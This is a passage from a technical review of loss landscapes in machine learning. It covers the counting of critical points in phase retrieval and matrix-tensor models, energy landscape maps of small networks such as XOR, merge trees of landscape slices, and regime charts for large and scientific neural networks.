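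In the matrix-tensor model, the Hessian at an uninformative critical point is also a noise matrix plus a signal, with a shift that moves all the eigenvalues by the same amount. The signal enters with a minus sign, so its eigenvalue splits off at the bottom, in the direction of downward curvature. It does so when θ exceeds 1, where

θ = (1/Δ₂) / √(1/Δ₂ + 2/Δ₃)

The numerator is the signal and the denominator is the noise. The tensor adds noise but no signal here, because m³ has no curvature at m = 0. With Δ₃ = 1, θ reaches 1 at 1/Δ₂ = 2, between the failures at 1.9 and the successes at 2.3.

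The shift depends on the energy of the minimum. At the highest minima, the smallest noise eigenvalue is 0, so the landscape is almost flat in some directions. Any eigenvalue that splits off below it is negative, which turns the minimum into a saddle with one downward direction, towards the signal. At lower minima, the smallest noise eigenvalue is positive, so an eigenvalue can split off without immediately making the minimum unstable. If the smallest noise eigenvalue is 0.1, in units where the noise eigenvalues span a range of 4, θ has to reach 1.37 before the minimum becomes unstable.

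Gradient flow depends on the highest minima because they are the most numerous and seem to have the largest basins. When N is large, a random start almost never lies in the basin of a lower minimum. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues took this idea from the physics of glasses and checked it with a separate calculation, using a closed set of equations that describes the path of gradient flow in the limit of infinite N. In these equations, a tiny initial overlap grows only if 1/Δ₂ exceeds √(1/Δ₂ + 2/Δ₃), which is the same condition. The result also agreed with an earlier numerical estimate of the threshold. Both calculations use the methods of theoretical physics, so the threshold is still a conjecture by mathematical standards.

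They add that the lower minima are harmless only because there are many dimensions. With only a few parameters, a random start has a real chance of falling into any minimum.

This escape requires the matrix. Bonnaire and colleagues describe the case with only a tensor, where bad minima at zero overlap remain at any finite signal strength. In the combined model, an algorithm called approximate message passing does better than gradient flow, since it already works when 1/Δ₂ exceeds 1.

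### Phase retrieval

Phase retrieval is the electric current problem with many unknowns. The learner has to recover d hidden numbers from n measurements. Each measurement takes a randomly weighted sum of the hidden numbers and records only its square. The problem arises in imaging because detectors record the intensity of light but not its phase. The version here uses real numbers, so each measurement loses only the sign of the sum.

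An early calculation gave a poor prediction. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, used the plain energy (y² − y*²)², where y* is the true value before squaring and y is the value that the guess implies. In a simulation with 2,048 unknowns and ten measurements for each, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian split off from the rest as the energy reached the level at which failed searches stop. The search then moved to the right answer, so the mechanism seemed to be the same as in the matrix-tensor model. But they predicted that gradient flow would need n/d above 13.8, while most of their simulations succeeded before n/d reached about 7, and they could not explain the difference.

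Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, made a much more accurate prediction for a slightly different energy:

ℓ(y, y*) = (y² − y*²)² / (a + y*²), with a = 0.01

The denominator keeps a few very large measurements from dominating the total. Because of this change, their thresholds cannot be compared with the earlier 13.8.

The Kac–Rice formula is harder to apply here because the energy is a sum over data points, not a Gaussian random function. Earlier work solved this problem by looking at the n pairs of values (y, y*), and Maillard and colleagues built on it. For a given overlap with the hidden numbers, the slope and curvature depend on the data mainly through these pairs. The pairs follow a Gaussian distribution at a random guess but a different one at a minimum, because the guess there is fitted to the data. The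 calculation weighs how unlikely each possible distribution is against how many minima it would produce. This requires a search over all distributions, which Maillard and colleagues reduced to a search over eight numbers.

Their result is an upper bound on the number of minima. It also counts any critical point where only a negligible share of the directions lead down, as long as the signal direction is not one of them. Without that condition, the calculation would never show the minima at zero overlap disappearing, however large n/d became.

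They then used the eigenvalue transition to check which of these minima are really stable. The table gives the thresholds at zero overlap and the corresponding number of measurements for 512 unknowns.

| n/d | Measurements for d = 512 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.76 | 1,413 | The highest minima become unstable towards the signal |
| about 4 | 2,048 | The most common minima become unstable |
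| 4.39 | 2,248 | The lowest minima become unstable |
| 7.49 | 3,835 | The bound on the complexity becomes negative |

Between 4.39 and 7.49, the formula still counts exponentially many minima, but each has a downhill direction towards the signal and so is a saddle. The formula does not account for this because it uses the overall distribution of the eigenvalues, which a single eigenvalue among d barely affects. The bad minima therefore disappear well before the count becomes negative.

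### Testing the thresholds with 512 unknowns

Ordinary simulations would not have tested these predictions fairly. Early in a search, the Hessian may have a downward direction towards the signal, but this direction later disappears. With infinitely many unknowns, the initial overlap is so close to zero that it cannot grow enough before then. With 512 unknowns, a typical initial overlap is 0.04, which has to grow only about 23-fold to reach 1. Even with a million unknowns, exponential growth from the initial overlap takes only about twice as long, so a larger simulation would hardly help. The same effect may also explain some of the unexpected successes in the 2020 simulations.

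Maillard and colleagues therefore held the overlap fixed for the first 60,000 steps of gradient descent, then let it change freely for up to 108,000 more. They ran between 1,000 and 2,400 searches at each setting, using new data for every search, and counted a search as successful if its final overlap exceeded 0.99. For searches that began at zero overlap, the success rate passed 50% near the threshold predicted for the most common minima.

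The failed searches also ended where the theory predicted. Their average energies lay inside the calculated range and close to the energy of the most common minima. The eigenvalues of the Hessian and the distribution of the pairs (y, y*) matched the predictions too. At these minima, y is close to y* in size for most measurements, even though the overlap with the hidden numbers is zero. A learner could therefore fit the data fairly well without finding out anything about those numbers.

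Searches that began with some knowledge of the signal agreed less well with the theory, succeeding with less data than it predicted. One reason is that the failed searches moved closer to the signal before getting stuck, instead of staying at their initial overlap with it. Allowing for this narrowed the gap but did not close it. Maillard and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes from the limited number of unknowns and from using the average count, which rare data sets can inflate.

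The theory also assumes that the most common minima are the ones that trap gradient descent, because nobody has calculated the sizes of the minima's basins. Maillard and colleagues work at the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics. They start from essentially rigorous formulas, but they have not proved the reduction to eight numbers.

### Proofs without the logarithm

Rigorous results of this kind used to require more data. Mei and colleagues needed on the order of d log d samples for a model with d parameters, because their approach required the landscape of the sample to resemble the landscape for unlimited data everywhere at once. The number of samples per parameter therefore has to grow with the size of the model, since log d is about 9 for 10,000 parameters and about 21 for a billion.

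In *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, Montanari and Saeed (2026) proved that a constant n/d can be enough. Their theorems apply to models that combine the inputs of each example into a single weighted sum. They also use the Kac–Rice formula, and give conditions under which the complexity of the minima is at most zero. Under these conditions, all the minima in the region they consider have almost the same training energy and distance from the true parameters.

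They call this "rate trivialisation", and it is weaker than having only one minimum. A landscape with d² minima would also have zero complexity, because d² grows more slowly than any exponential. Montanari and Saeed expect the minimum to be unique but have not proved it.

Their main example is linear regression with the Tukey loss, which limits the influence of outliers. For an error t, the loss is

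ℓ(t) = (κ²/6) × [1 − (1 − t²/κ²)³] if |t| ≤ κ, and κ²/6 otherwise

With κ = 1, the Tukey loss is 0.005 for an error of 0.1 and 0.167 for an error of either 1 or 10. Half the squared error is almost the same as the Tukey loss for small errors, but it is 50 for an error of 10. The Tukey loss is not convex because it levels off. When the parameters are far from their true values, most errors exceed κ, so the landscape is nearly flat.

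Montanari and Saeed tested how the landscape changes with n/d by running gradient descent with d = 200. They generated 30 data sets for each combination of n/d and noise level, and ran 30 searches from random starts on each. They measured the largest distance between any two end points and counted how many groups the end points formed. All the searches on a data set ended in the same place when n/d was large, but they ended in different places when n/d was below a threshold that depended on the noise.

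When 98% of the data points have noise of about 0.35 in size and the rest are outliers with ten times as much, the predicted threshold for n/d is about 5. The prediction comes from the curvature at the right minimum. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian there shrinks as n/d falls, and the threshold is the value of n/d at which it reaches zero. In simulations with 10,000 data points, the smallest eigenvalue approached zero near the predicted threshold.

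This exact threshold is a conjecture, and the proof covers only much larger amounts of data. For this type of regression, the proof requires n/d to exceed at least 9 + 18 log(n/d), which is impossible when n/d is below about 90. The theorem removes the logarithmic growth, but a practitioner could not use it to decide how much data to collect.

The guarantee also applies only within a fixed distance of the true parameters. Other minima may exist in the nearly flat region farther out, where the training energy is much higher. Gradient descent did not end in any of these in the experiments, but every run started from a vector of the same length as the true parameter vector.

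### Why counting minima overstates the difficulty

In phase retrieval, gradient descent starts to succeed at an n/d of about 4, but the bound on the complexity of the minima becomes negative only at 7.49. Waiting for the bound to rule out bad minima would mean collecting almost twice as much data as necessary. At n/d = 6.5, the bound is 0.007, which corresponds to roughly 36 minima for 512 unknowns. Under Pavlovskaia and colleagues' limit of six minima, this problem would not be in the easy regime, although it is well past the threshold for gradient descent.

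A count gives every minimum the same weight, whether or not searches reach it. In the matrix-tensor model, the deep minima remain stable the longest, but random starts almost never lead to them. Counting only the minima that attract most searches, and checking each for a way down towards the signal, would measure difficulty better.

A low count of minima can also be misleading, because trivialisation removes minima but not necessarily saddles. In phase retrieval, saddles at zero overlap remain at every finite n/d, so a random start is still near points where the slope is weak. Learning can then be slow or fail, as it does with parity.

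All these thresholds rely on the assumptions that the inputs are Gaussian, the examples are independent, and one hidden list of numbers determines the labels, apart from any noise. Montanari and Saeed allow some correlation between inputs, as long as the data do not vary far more in some directions than in others. Photographs and sentences have much more structure. Maillard and colleagues cite recent work that extends the counting method to structured data, and they expect their own approach to apply to other models with one or several hidden directions.

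The escape along a single eigenvalue may also be less common in ordinary learning problems. In phase retrieval, a guess and its negative fit equally well, so the average slope at zero overlap does not favour either one. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues point out that most learning problems lack this symmetry, and that on them even simple linear regression usually does better than random guessing. Their theory would need extending to cover such problems.

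The calculations also need a known distribution of data sets to average over. A researcher with only the 150 Iris flowers does not have that distribution, so would still have to map the landscape.

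## What do landscape maps of small neural networks show?

Maps of small neural networks mostly show many minima that fit the data about equally well. Chemists made the first of these maps with the transition-state searches they use for molecules. The searches need a smooth landscape, so the networks use tanh, an S-shaped transfer function with values between −1 and 1.

### The first maps

Ballard and colleagues mapped networks that predict how three atoms will settle. From a random start, the atoms move downhill in energy until they form a triangle or one of three straight lines, each with a different atom in the middle. The network has one hidden layer. It takes the three starting distances between the atoms and gives a probability for each of the four outcomes.

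| Hidden nodes | Parameters | Minima found | Transition states found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 162 | 1,504 |
| 4 | 36 | 2,559 | 10,112 |
| 5 | 44 | 4,752 | 18,779 |
| 6 | 52 | 19,045 | 34,052 |

On new data, networks at the lower minima all made nearly the same errors as the network at the global minimum. For a network at a higher minimum, 20% to 40% of the test cases were ones that it got wrong and the global-minimum network got right, or the reverse. Larger networks had more minima and also fitted the training data better.

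A second network, with ten hidden nodes and about 8,000 parameters, classified handwritten digits after training on 1,000 images. The map had a single funnel at every regularisation strength Ballard and colleagues tried, and all the minima had similar energies. They found 142 minima, and the path from one to another crossed about three transition states on average. The error rate on new images was between 13.3% and 16.2% at every minimum, but the minima fell into groups that misclassified different images, a difference the tree does not show.

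A model with few parameters can still have many poor minima. Ballard and colleagues also fitted a curve, the product of two sine waves and a decaying exponential, to 100 noisy points. The curve has five parameters, but they found 89 minima, and only the lowest fitted the data well.

They also tested whether training reaches the lowest possible energy when that energy is known. They trained one digit network, used its outputs as labels for new images, and trained a second network of the same size on those labels. Copying the first network's weights would give the second an energy of zero, but training stalled at about 0.016. This experiment used a larger hidden layer and no weight penalty, so it does not contradict the single-funnel map.

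### A network that learns exclusive or

The exclusive-or function (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. It is the parity function for two bits, and a network needs at least two hidden nodes to compute it. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, chose it because the problem is small enough for a nearly complete list of minima. Their network has two inputs, two outputs and between one and six hidden nodes, which gives it 7 to 32 parameters. Its energy is

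E(W) = −¼ Σ log p(correct answer) + λ‖W‖²

where the sum runs over the four possible inputs and ‖W‖² is the sum of all the squared parameters.

Symmetric copies of a solution were counted as one. Swapping two hidden nodes leaves the output unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a node. A layer of n nodes therefore has n! × 2ⁿ equivalent settings, or 46,080 for six nodes (Niroomand and Wales, 2023, *Physics-Inspired Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*).

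Mehta and colleagues first fixed λ at 10⁻⁶ and added hidden nodes. A network with two hidden nodes can compute XOR, but some of its minima failed to separate the four inputs. With three or more nodes, every minimum on the map fitted all four. The extra nodes removed the bad minima, much as extra centres do in Gaussian mixtures. Going from two to three nodes also shrank the map's vertical scale by a factor of 5,000. Further nodes added more minima, but these differed only slightly in energy.

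The number of transition states per minimum also grew with the number of nodes, but in the three-atom maps it fell from about nine to fewer than two. This suggests that the larger three-atom maps are missing many transition states.

With six hidden nodes, the landscape changed with λ as follows.

| λ | Minima on the map | Probability given to the correct answer | Hidden nodes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
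| 10⁻² | two | 0.85 to 0.91 | six at one minimum, three at the other |
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ | more as λ falls | 0.99 or higher | four to six |
| 10⁻⁶ | the most | 0.99 or higher | six at every minimum |

The minimum with three working nodes is the solution of a smaller network inside the larger one. If every weight into and out of a new node is zero, the energy has no slope in any of the new directions, so a point of zero slope in the small network also has zero slope in the larger one, although it may become a saddle. The two-node solution always became a saddle when nodes were added. In a six-node network it has four downward directions, even though two nodes are enough for the task.

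Mehta and colleagues suggest compressing networks by using minima that leave some nodes unused. These sparser networks were also less sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Mehta and colleagues conclude that a three-node minimum always exists in larger networks, but their maps show that this depends on λ, since every minimum at λ = 10⁻⁶ uses all six nodes.

The maps mostly leave out one bad minimum, where all the weights are zero and both answers have probability ½. Each bit alone is uncorrelated with the XOR of the two, so small weights improve the fit only in proportion to their fourth power, while the penalty grows with their square. For a network with one hidden node, the barrier to leaving this minimum was only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. But a large enough λ makes this minimum the lowest point on the landscape, just as a strong prior makes the whole table the lowest point in bi-clustering.

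These results apply to one version of the energy. Earlier studies of XOR disagreed about whether bad minima exist, partly because they used different networks and losses. In *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, Coetzee and Stonick (1996) found that even small networks have very many points of zero slope, and that saddles vastly outnumber minima.

### Why a weight penalty simplifies the landscape

The penalty λ‖W‖² adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction, which matters most where the data leave the landscape flat. For example, adding 5 to both output biases of the XOR network changes none of its probabilities, so without a penalty each solution is a line of equally good settings. The penalty is smallest at the point on that line where the two biases sum to zero, so that point becomes the best setting.

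Penalizing large weights also gives finite positions to minima that would otherwise lie at infinity. For example, the energy log(1 + e⁻ʷ) keeps falling as the weight w grows. With an added penalty of λw², the best weight is 2.8 when λ is 0.01 and 10.7 when λ is one millionth. As λ shrinks, the minimum moves farther out into a region with almost no slope.

A stronger penalty removes a local minimum by bringing it together with a transition state. In the electric current example, where the prior favoured the right answer, the bad valley was at −1 − √(1 − λ) and the ridge at −1 + √(1 − λ). The climb out of the valley was

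barrier = 4(1 − λ)^(3/2)

This falls to 0.004 at λ = 0.99, and at λ = 1 the valley and the ridge meet and disappear. Mehta and colleagues explain the falling number of minima in their maps this way. They add that the climbs from the lower surviving minima to the higher ones generally increase.

Researchers can also change λ to explore a landscape too large to map. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, used the penalty to probe deep networks trained on handwritten digits. They showed that saddles govern the abrupt changes in what a network learns, and found transitions between models that encode different sets of digits.

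### More layers and less data

The early maps covered networks with one hidden layer. *Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks* (Verpoort, Lee and Wales, 2020) mapped deeper ones and varied the amount of training data. Shallow networks and networks with plenty of data had funnelled landscapes. Deep networks with little data had more minima, but the minima had similar energies and were separated by low barriers. Such a map would look like Pavlovskaia and colleagues' regime III if judged only by its number of minima. The low barriers help explain why ordinary training still reaches low energies, although a low energy on a small training set does not guarantee good predictions.

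In *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks*, Becker, Zhang and Lee (2018) found that adding layers to a spin-glass model of a neural network, while keeping the number of parameters the same, reduced the number of points of zero slope in its landscape. This may not hold for networks trained on real data.

Niroomand and Wales used the trees to find out which weights matter. They mapped small networks trained on a checkerboard pattern and on credit card fraud, then looked for weights whose values were nearly the same at all the minima in a branch. In the fraud network, the branch with the global minimum had three such weights, all attached to the same input. Shuffling them reduced the best score from about 0.95 to 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shuffling three randomly chosen weights reduced it only to about 0.90.

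### Merge trees from slices of larger networks

Listing minima is impractical for larger networks, so some researchers map a small slice of the landscape around one trained network. They choose a few directions in the model space, change all the parameters together along those directions, and record the energy at each point of a grid. In two dimensions, the slice is

f(a, b) = E(θ + aδ₁ + bδ₂)

where θ is the trained network and δ₁ and δ₂ are the directions. These can be random, but researchers often choose the directions in which the energy curves most sharply upward.

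The merge tree computed from this grid is the same kind of tree as an energy landscape map, but it describes only the slice. The persistence of a minimum is its depth below the saddle where its branch joins that of a deeper minimum.

In *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* (2024), Xie, Geniesse and colleagues compared these trees with the networks' performance. One test used ResNet-20, an image classifier with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With these connections, the classifier averaged 92% accuracy, and its slice had one minimum and no saddles. Without them, accuracy was 90% and the tree had many branches. A second test used networks trained to satisfy the equation for a moving wave. As the wave speed rose, the tree gained saddles and the error grew. The networks failed at speeds of about 7 and above.

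In both tests, networks whose landscapes had more saddles performed worse, but average persistence showed no consistent pattern. It was higher for the better image classifier and lower for the better wave networks. Shallow dents may explain this. A landscape with one basin of depth 4 has an average of 4, but adding nine dents of depth 0.1 lowers the average to 0.49, even though it makes the landscape rougher.

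Geniesse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles*, extended the wave experiment to three- and four-dimensional slices. Successful networks again had simpler trees, and the trees varied most between training runs near the wave speed at which networks began to fail. But the shape of a basin did not reliably indicate whether training had gone well. Successful wave networks sat in steep funnels and failed ones in flat bowls, whereas networks that outlined pets in photographs had deeper basins when the learning rate was badly chosen.

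A newer statistic has had similarly mixed results. In *Landscaper*, Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) express each minimum's persistence as a share of the slice's energy range and multiply it by the share of grid points in the minimum's basin. They then average these products over the minima. Low values are meant to indicate a smooth landscape. Among three image classifiers, the value was 0.13 for a well-trained network, 0.23 for an undertrained one and 0.29 for one that had memorised its data. Among six networks that predict the outcome of chemical reactions, the statistic closely tracked the error on new experiments (rank correlation 0.93). But it did not significantly predict which of two networks was better at estimating molecular properties, while a simple measure of curvature did.

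The formula also has a weakness in that it can rate a landscape with more traps as smoother. If two equal basins have barriers half as high as the energy range, the score is 0.25, but with ten such basins it drops to 0.05, which counts as smoother.

### How a slice can hide or invent minima

A slice of a landscape doesn't show the minima that lie outside it. For example, the earlier landscape with ten independent parameters, each with two valleys, has 1,024 minima, but a slice that varies only two of the parameters shows four of them.

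A slice can also make a saddle look like a minimum by leaving out the directions in which the energy falls. For example, the energy (uv − 4)² has a saddle at (0, 0), but along the line u = −v it equals (u² + 4)², which is lowest at that point. Choosing the directions of sharpest upward curvature makes this mistake more likely, because they tend to lead up the walls of a valley rather than out of it.

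Barriers measured in a slice are also unreliable, because a path confined to the slice cannot leave it to go around an obstacle. The measured barrier between two minima is therefore at least as high as the true one, apart from errors due to the grid. Chen and colleagues found basins that looked separate in three dimensions but belonged to a single valley in five. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the same problem with straight lines between trained networks. Such a line can pass through high loss even when a curved path of low loss connects the two networks.

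Adding dimensions to a slice of the landscape can make the picture more complicated. Geniesse and colleagues found many more minima and saddles when they added a fourth dimension, although the overall shape of the landscape stayed similar. The number of minima found in a slice therefore depends on how many directions the slice includes, and cannot be used as the number of minima in the network's full landscape.

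### What the maps cannot reach

Each added direction multiplies the number of energy calculations, which soon becomes too large. At the 41 points per direction that Geniesse and colleagues use, a slice needs 68,921 calculations in three dimensions, 2.8 million in four and about 10¹⁶ in ten. Chen and colleagues usually use no more than five directions. They can sample more directions with fewer points, but may then miss narrow basins.

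Researchers have made full maps only for networks far smaller than those in current use, which can have billions of parameters. The number of minima tends to grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and the full matrix of second derivatives for a billion parameters would have 10¹⁸ entries. Many modern networks also use ReLU nodes, which create sharp creases in the landscape where standard transition-state searches do not apply.

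A slice around one trained network also cannot show how that network relates to solutions elsewhere. *LossLens* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines merge trees with comparisons between separately trained networks. These comparisons show whether low-energy paths connect the networks and how similarly they represent the same data.

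## How are large neural networks sorted into regimes?

Large neural networks have too many minima to map, so researchers sort the networks into regimes using a few measurements taken where training ends. They train many networks with different settings and measure each one. Then they draw a chart with the settings on its axes and mark where the measurements change qualitatively.

### Three measurements at trained solutions

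The Hessian sharpness of a solution is the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the landscape curves up most steeply. It limits the step size of gradient descent. If the step size is larger than 2 divided by the sharpness, the search overshoots the minimum by more each time. In the electric current example, the curvature at x = 2 is 8, so the limit is 0.25. With a step size of 0.3, each step is 0.3 times the slope, and a search that starts 0.01 from the minimum lands 0.014 away on the other side, then about 0.02 away on the original side.

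Measuring the sharpness of a language model takes a lot of compute, because the standard method can need hundreds of calculations with second derivatives. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, use a substitute that takes less compute. They divide 2 by the smallest step along the next update that would raise the energy, which they can usually find with five or six evaluations of the energy. They use this measure to show that sharpness keeps rising during the training of models with up to 7 billion parameters, as it does in small networks.

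Mode connectivity describes the route between two separately trained networks, θ and θ′:

mc(θ, θ′) = ½[E(θ) + E(θ′)] − E(γ(t*))

Here γ is a curve from one network to the other, which an algorithm has bent to keep the energy along it low. t* is the point where the energy on the curve differs most from the average energy of the two ends. A negative value means the curve crosses a barrier, and a value near zero means the energy stays level. A positive value means the curve passes through lower energy than its ends, so training stopped before reaching a good minimum.

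The measured connectivity depends heavily on the curve used to join two solutions. In the earlier landscape (uv − 4)², the straight line between the solutions (1, 4) and (4, 1) gives a connectivity of −5.06. A smooth curve pulled towards (1.5, 1.5) never rises above 0.004, so its connectivity is −0.004. A negative value therefore shows only that the algorithm failed to find a level path.

The third measurement compares the outputs of two networks on the same inputs. The usual score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. For networks with a single output, CKA equals the squared correlation between their outputs. If one network gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for three inputs and another gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 and CKA is 0.25. For networks with several outputs, CKA is high if inputs that produce similar outputs in one network also produce similar outputs in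 the other.

### Load and temperature

In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) combined these measurements in charts based on thousands of trained networks. One axis of each chart is the load, the amount and quality of the data relative to the size of the model. They varied it by changing the width of the network, the number of training examples or the share of wrong labels. The other axis is the temperature, the amount of noise in training, which rises with smaller batches of examples and larger steps. They also treated the regularisation strength λ as a kind of temperature.

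Load changes the landscape itself, while batch size and step size change only which parts of it a search reaches. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes the effect as a trade-off in which noisy training tends to find wide basins and quieter training finds deeper ones. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) uses other axes, plotting temperature, defined as step size divided by batch size, against a measure of the initial weights' spread.

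In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on small photographs in ten classes. They varied the network's width and the batch size, and averaged five runs at each setting. Their charts of the results had four regions, which they call phases.

| Phase | Training energy | Sharpness | Mode connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | high | high | negative |
| II | high | high | positive |
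| III | low | low | negative |
| IV | low | low | near zero |

Phase IV has two parts, because output similarity rises gradually from IV-A to IV-B. Accuracy on new images was highest in IV-B, where separately trained networks are well connected, give similar outputs and lie at flat minima. The same pattern held for other image data, other architectures and machine translation.

Sharpness alone would not have identified the best networks. Networks in phases III and IV-A were almost equally flat, but those in III were less accurate. Adding wrong labels made the networks worse but hardly changed their sharpness. More training data made the networks more accurate, even though their minima became sharper and their connectivity got worse. Only output similarity improved along with accuracy.

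In one case, a flatter minimum gave worse results. Yang and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels and looked at narrow networks, whose solutions are poorly connected. The most accurate of these networks were in phases I and II, at sharp points where training had not converged. Networks of the same width in phase III reached a training energy of almost zero at flatter points, but did worse on new images. They attribute this to too little noise, which kept the search from exploring further. They saw this effect only when the step size stayed constant throughout training.

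### Using a regime to choose settings

A regime chart is more useful if it predicts which change would improve a network. *A Three-regime Model of Network Pruning* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a chart can do this for pruning, which shrinks a trained network by deleting its smallest weights and retraining the rest. In the paper's charts, load is the share of weights kept, and temperature is the noise in training before pruning. Shorter training counts as a higher temperature.

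To measure connectivity, Zhou and colleagues retrained two copies of each pruned network with different random batches and followed the straight line between the results. In regime I, there is a barrier on this line. Regimes II-A and II-B have no barrier, but the two networks' outputs differ in II-A and are similar in II-B. From this they made a rule to raise the temperature only if the connectivity is below −0.05.

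For example, networks are usually trained fully before pruning, which here meant 160 passes through the data. With only 5%, 7% or 10% of the weights kept, the connectivity was below the threshold, and shorter training gave a better pruned network. With 14%, 20% or 40% kept, there was no barrier, and full training was better. The rule was right at all six densities. It also needs only one full training run, whereas trying two temperatures needs two.

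In *MD tree*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) used landscape measurements to diagnose networks whose training settings are unknown. The first task is to determine whether the batch size was too large or too small. Their method checks training error, then connectivity, then sharpness or similarity, always in that order. It learns only the thresholds for these tests, using networks with known faults.

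They used networks trained at 1,690 combinations of model size, data and batch size, and tested the method on a matching set trained with 10% wrong labels. After learning from 96 networks, the method answered the first question correctly in 87.7% of cases. A decision tree that used training and validation errors was about 15 percentage points less accurate. Thresholds learned from networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters gave the right answer 83% of the time on a test set with networks of up to 45 million parameters. Accuracy rose to 91% when the learning set included networks with 100,000 parameters. Smaller networks nearly always had barriers between them, so they provided little information about where to set the connectivity threshold.

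The second question is whether it would help more to enlarge the model or to change the batch size. Accuracy on this question never exceeded 80%, but connectivity can still help. For example, two networks both had high training errors, so a standard check would have called both underfitted. The poorly connected one needed to be larger, while the well-connected one needed a different batch size.

Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, checked how widely the phases occur. They trained about 2,500 networks with between 11,000 and 900 million parameters, in twelve groups: ten for images, one for language and one for a physical equation. All the phases appeared in every group, but their positions and shapes on the chart varied. (Their definitions swap the labels IV-A and IV-B, although their results again give IV-B as the most accurate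 phase.)

The phases also affected how well networks could be combined. Combining the predictions of several networks helped most where the networks were well connected, and averaging the weights of separately trained networks reduced accuracy where a barrier separated them. The physics group was an exception to the pattern for sharpness, since its best networks were at sharp minima.

### Regimes in scientific models

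In *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied five families of such scientific models. Physics-informed networks learn to satisfy an equation. Neural operators learn to turn one function, such as a pattern of heat sources, into another, such as the resulting temperatures. Neural differential equations learn how a system changes from moment to moment. The other two families are physics-informed versions of neural operators and neural differential equations.

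Their main example is a physics-informed network for convection, with the equation

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

The solution is a wave, sin(x − βt), that moves at speed β without changing shape. The energy is the average squared amount by which the network's output violates the equation at chosen points, called collocation points, plus a similar term for the starting and boundary conditions. In one unit of time, the wave travels about four wavelengths when β is 25 and eight when β is 50. The network has to reproduce all these oscillations, so a larger β makes the problem harder.

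The charts have physical difficulty on one axis and the number of collocation points or training examples on the other. They show three regimes.

| Regime | Training error | Test error | Where it usually occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, well-trained | low | low | easy physics, plenty of data |
| II, under-trained | high | high | hard physics, even with plenty of data |
| III, over-trained | low | high | too little data |

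Wang and colleagues define these regimes by the two errors alone, regardless of the shape of a network's landscape. The bi-clustering regimes have the same numbers but depend on the minima in the map.

All five families showed the three regimes, and physics-informed networks showed them on four equations. This is partly because of how the regimes are defined. One threshold for training error and one for test error divide a chart into at most four parts, and a network that fits its training data badly will seldom do well on the test. A chart that runs from easy to hard problems and from little data to plenty is therefore likely to show these three regimes. The positions of the boundaries are more informative. The boundaries were sharp for physics-informed networks and more gradual for neural operators and neural differential equations.

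### Moving the boundary

The boundary between well-trained and under-trained convection networks depended on the training method. With the standard method, which adds violations of the equation to the energy as a penalty, training began to fail at a β of about 25. When Wang and colleagues used the augmented Lagrangian method, the boundary moved to about 50. This method enforces the equation more strictly by increasing the penalty in stages and adjusting another term after each stage. Regime III remained with this method, but its boundaries shifted.

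This comparison has two weaknesses. The standard runs had 2,000 iterations and the augmented Lagrangian runs had 100,000, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. Wang and colleagues also set the error thresholds separately for each method. The training threshold was 0.0038 for the standard method and 0.0334 for the augmented Lagrangian, nearly nine times as lenient, which could by itself move the boundary to the right. They checked that the regimes persisted when the thresholds changed by 20%, but the gap between the two methods' thresholds is much larger.

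A curriculum also moved the training boundary to about 50, with a stricter threshold than the other two methods. It started with a slow wave and gradually sped it up, so each stage began from a network that had nearly solved the problem. It also reduced the test error in regime III. When β reached 30, the augmented Lagrangian method needed at least 5,000 collocation points to stay accurate, while the curriculum was more accurate with only 1,000. But the curriculum used 280,000 iterations, even more than the augmented Lagrangian method.

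No method was best everywhere. One method, which uses second derivatives to refine a trained network, cut test error by about half in parts of regime I where data were limited. At large β, where improvement was most needed, it was unstable and helped little on average. A practitioner would therefore need some idea of a network's regime before choosing a method.

### When sharpness and flatness misled

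Sharpness was a poor guide to success in these models. In one convection network with β = 5, the largest eigenvalue rose steeply while the training energy fell fastest, as the network entered a narrow valley that led to a good solution. Across settings, some well-trained neural operators for another equation also had larger eigenvalues than the poorly trained ones. Wang and colleagues call this deceptive sharpness.

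They also found that flatness can be deceptive. For an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, networks given a fast reaction often stopped on plateaus like those in parity learning, where the curvature was small but the energy was high. Networks given a slower reaction reached sharper minima and fitted the equation better.

Low curvature is therefore evidence of a flat minimum only if the energy is also low. This partly explains the difference from Yang and colleagues' charts, where the flat phases all had low training energy, but not why the best scientific models were sharp. Schürholt and colleagues suggest that small steps may trap physics-informed networks in flat local minima while the global minima are sharp, but they leave this for further study.

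### No barrier in the way

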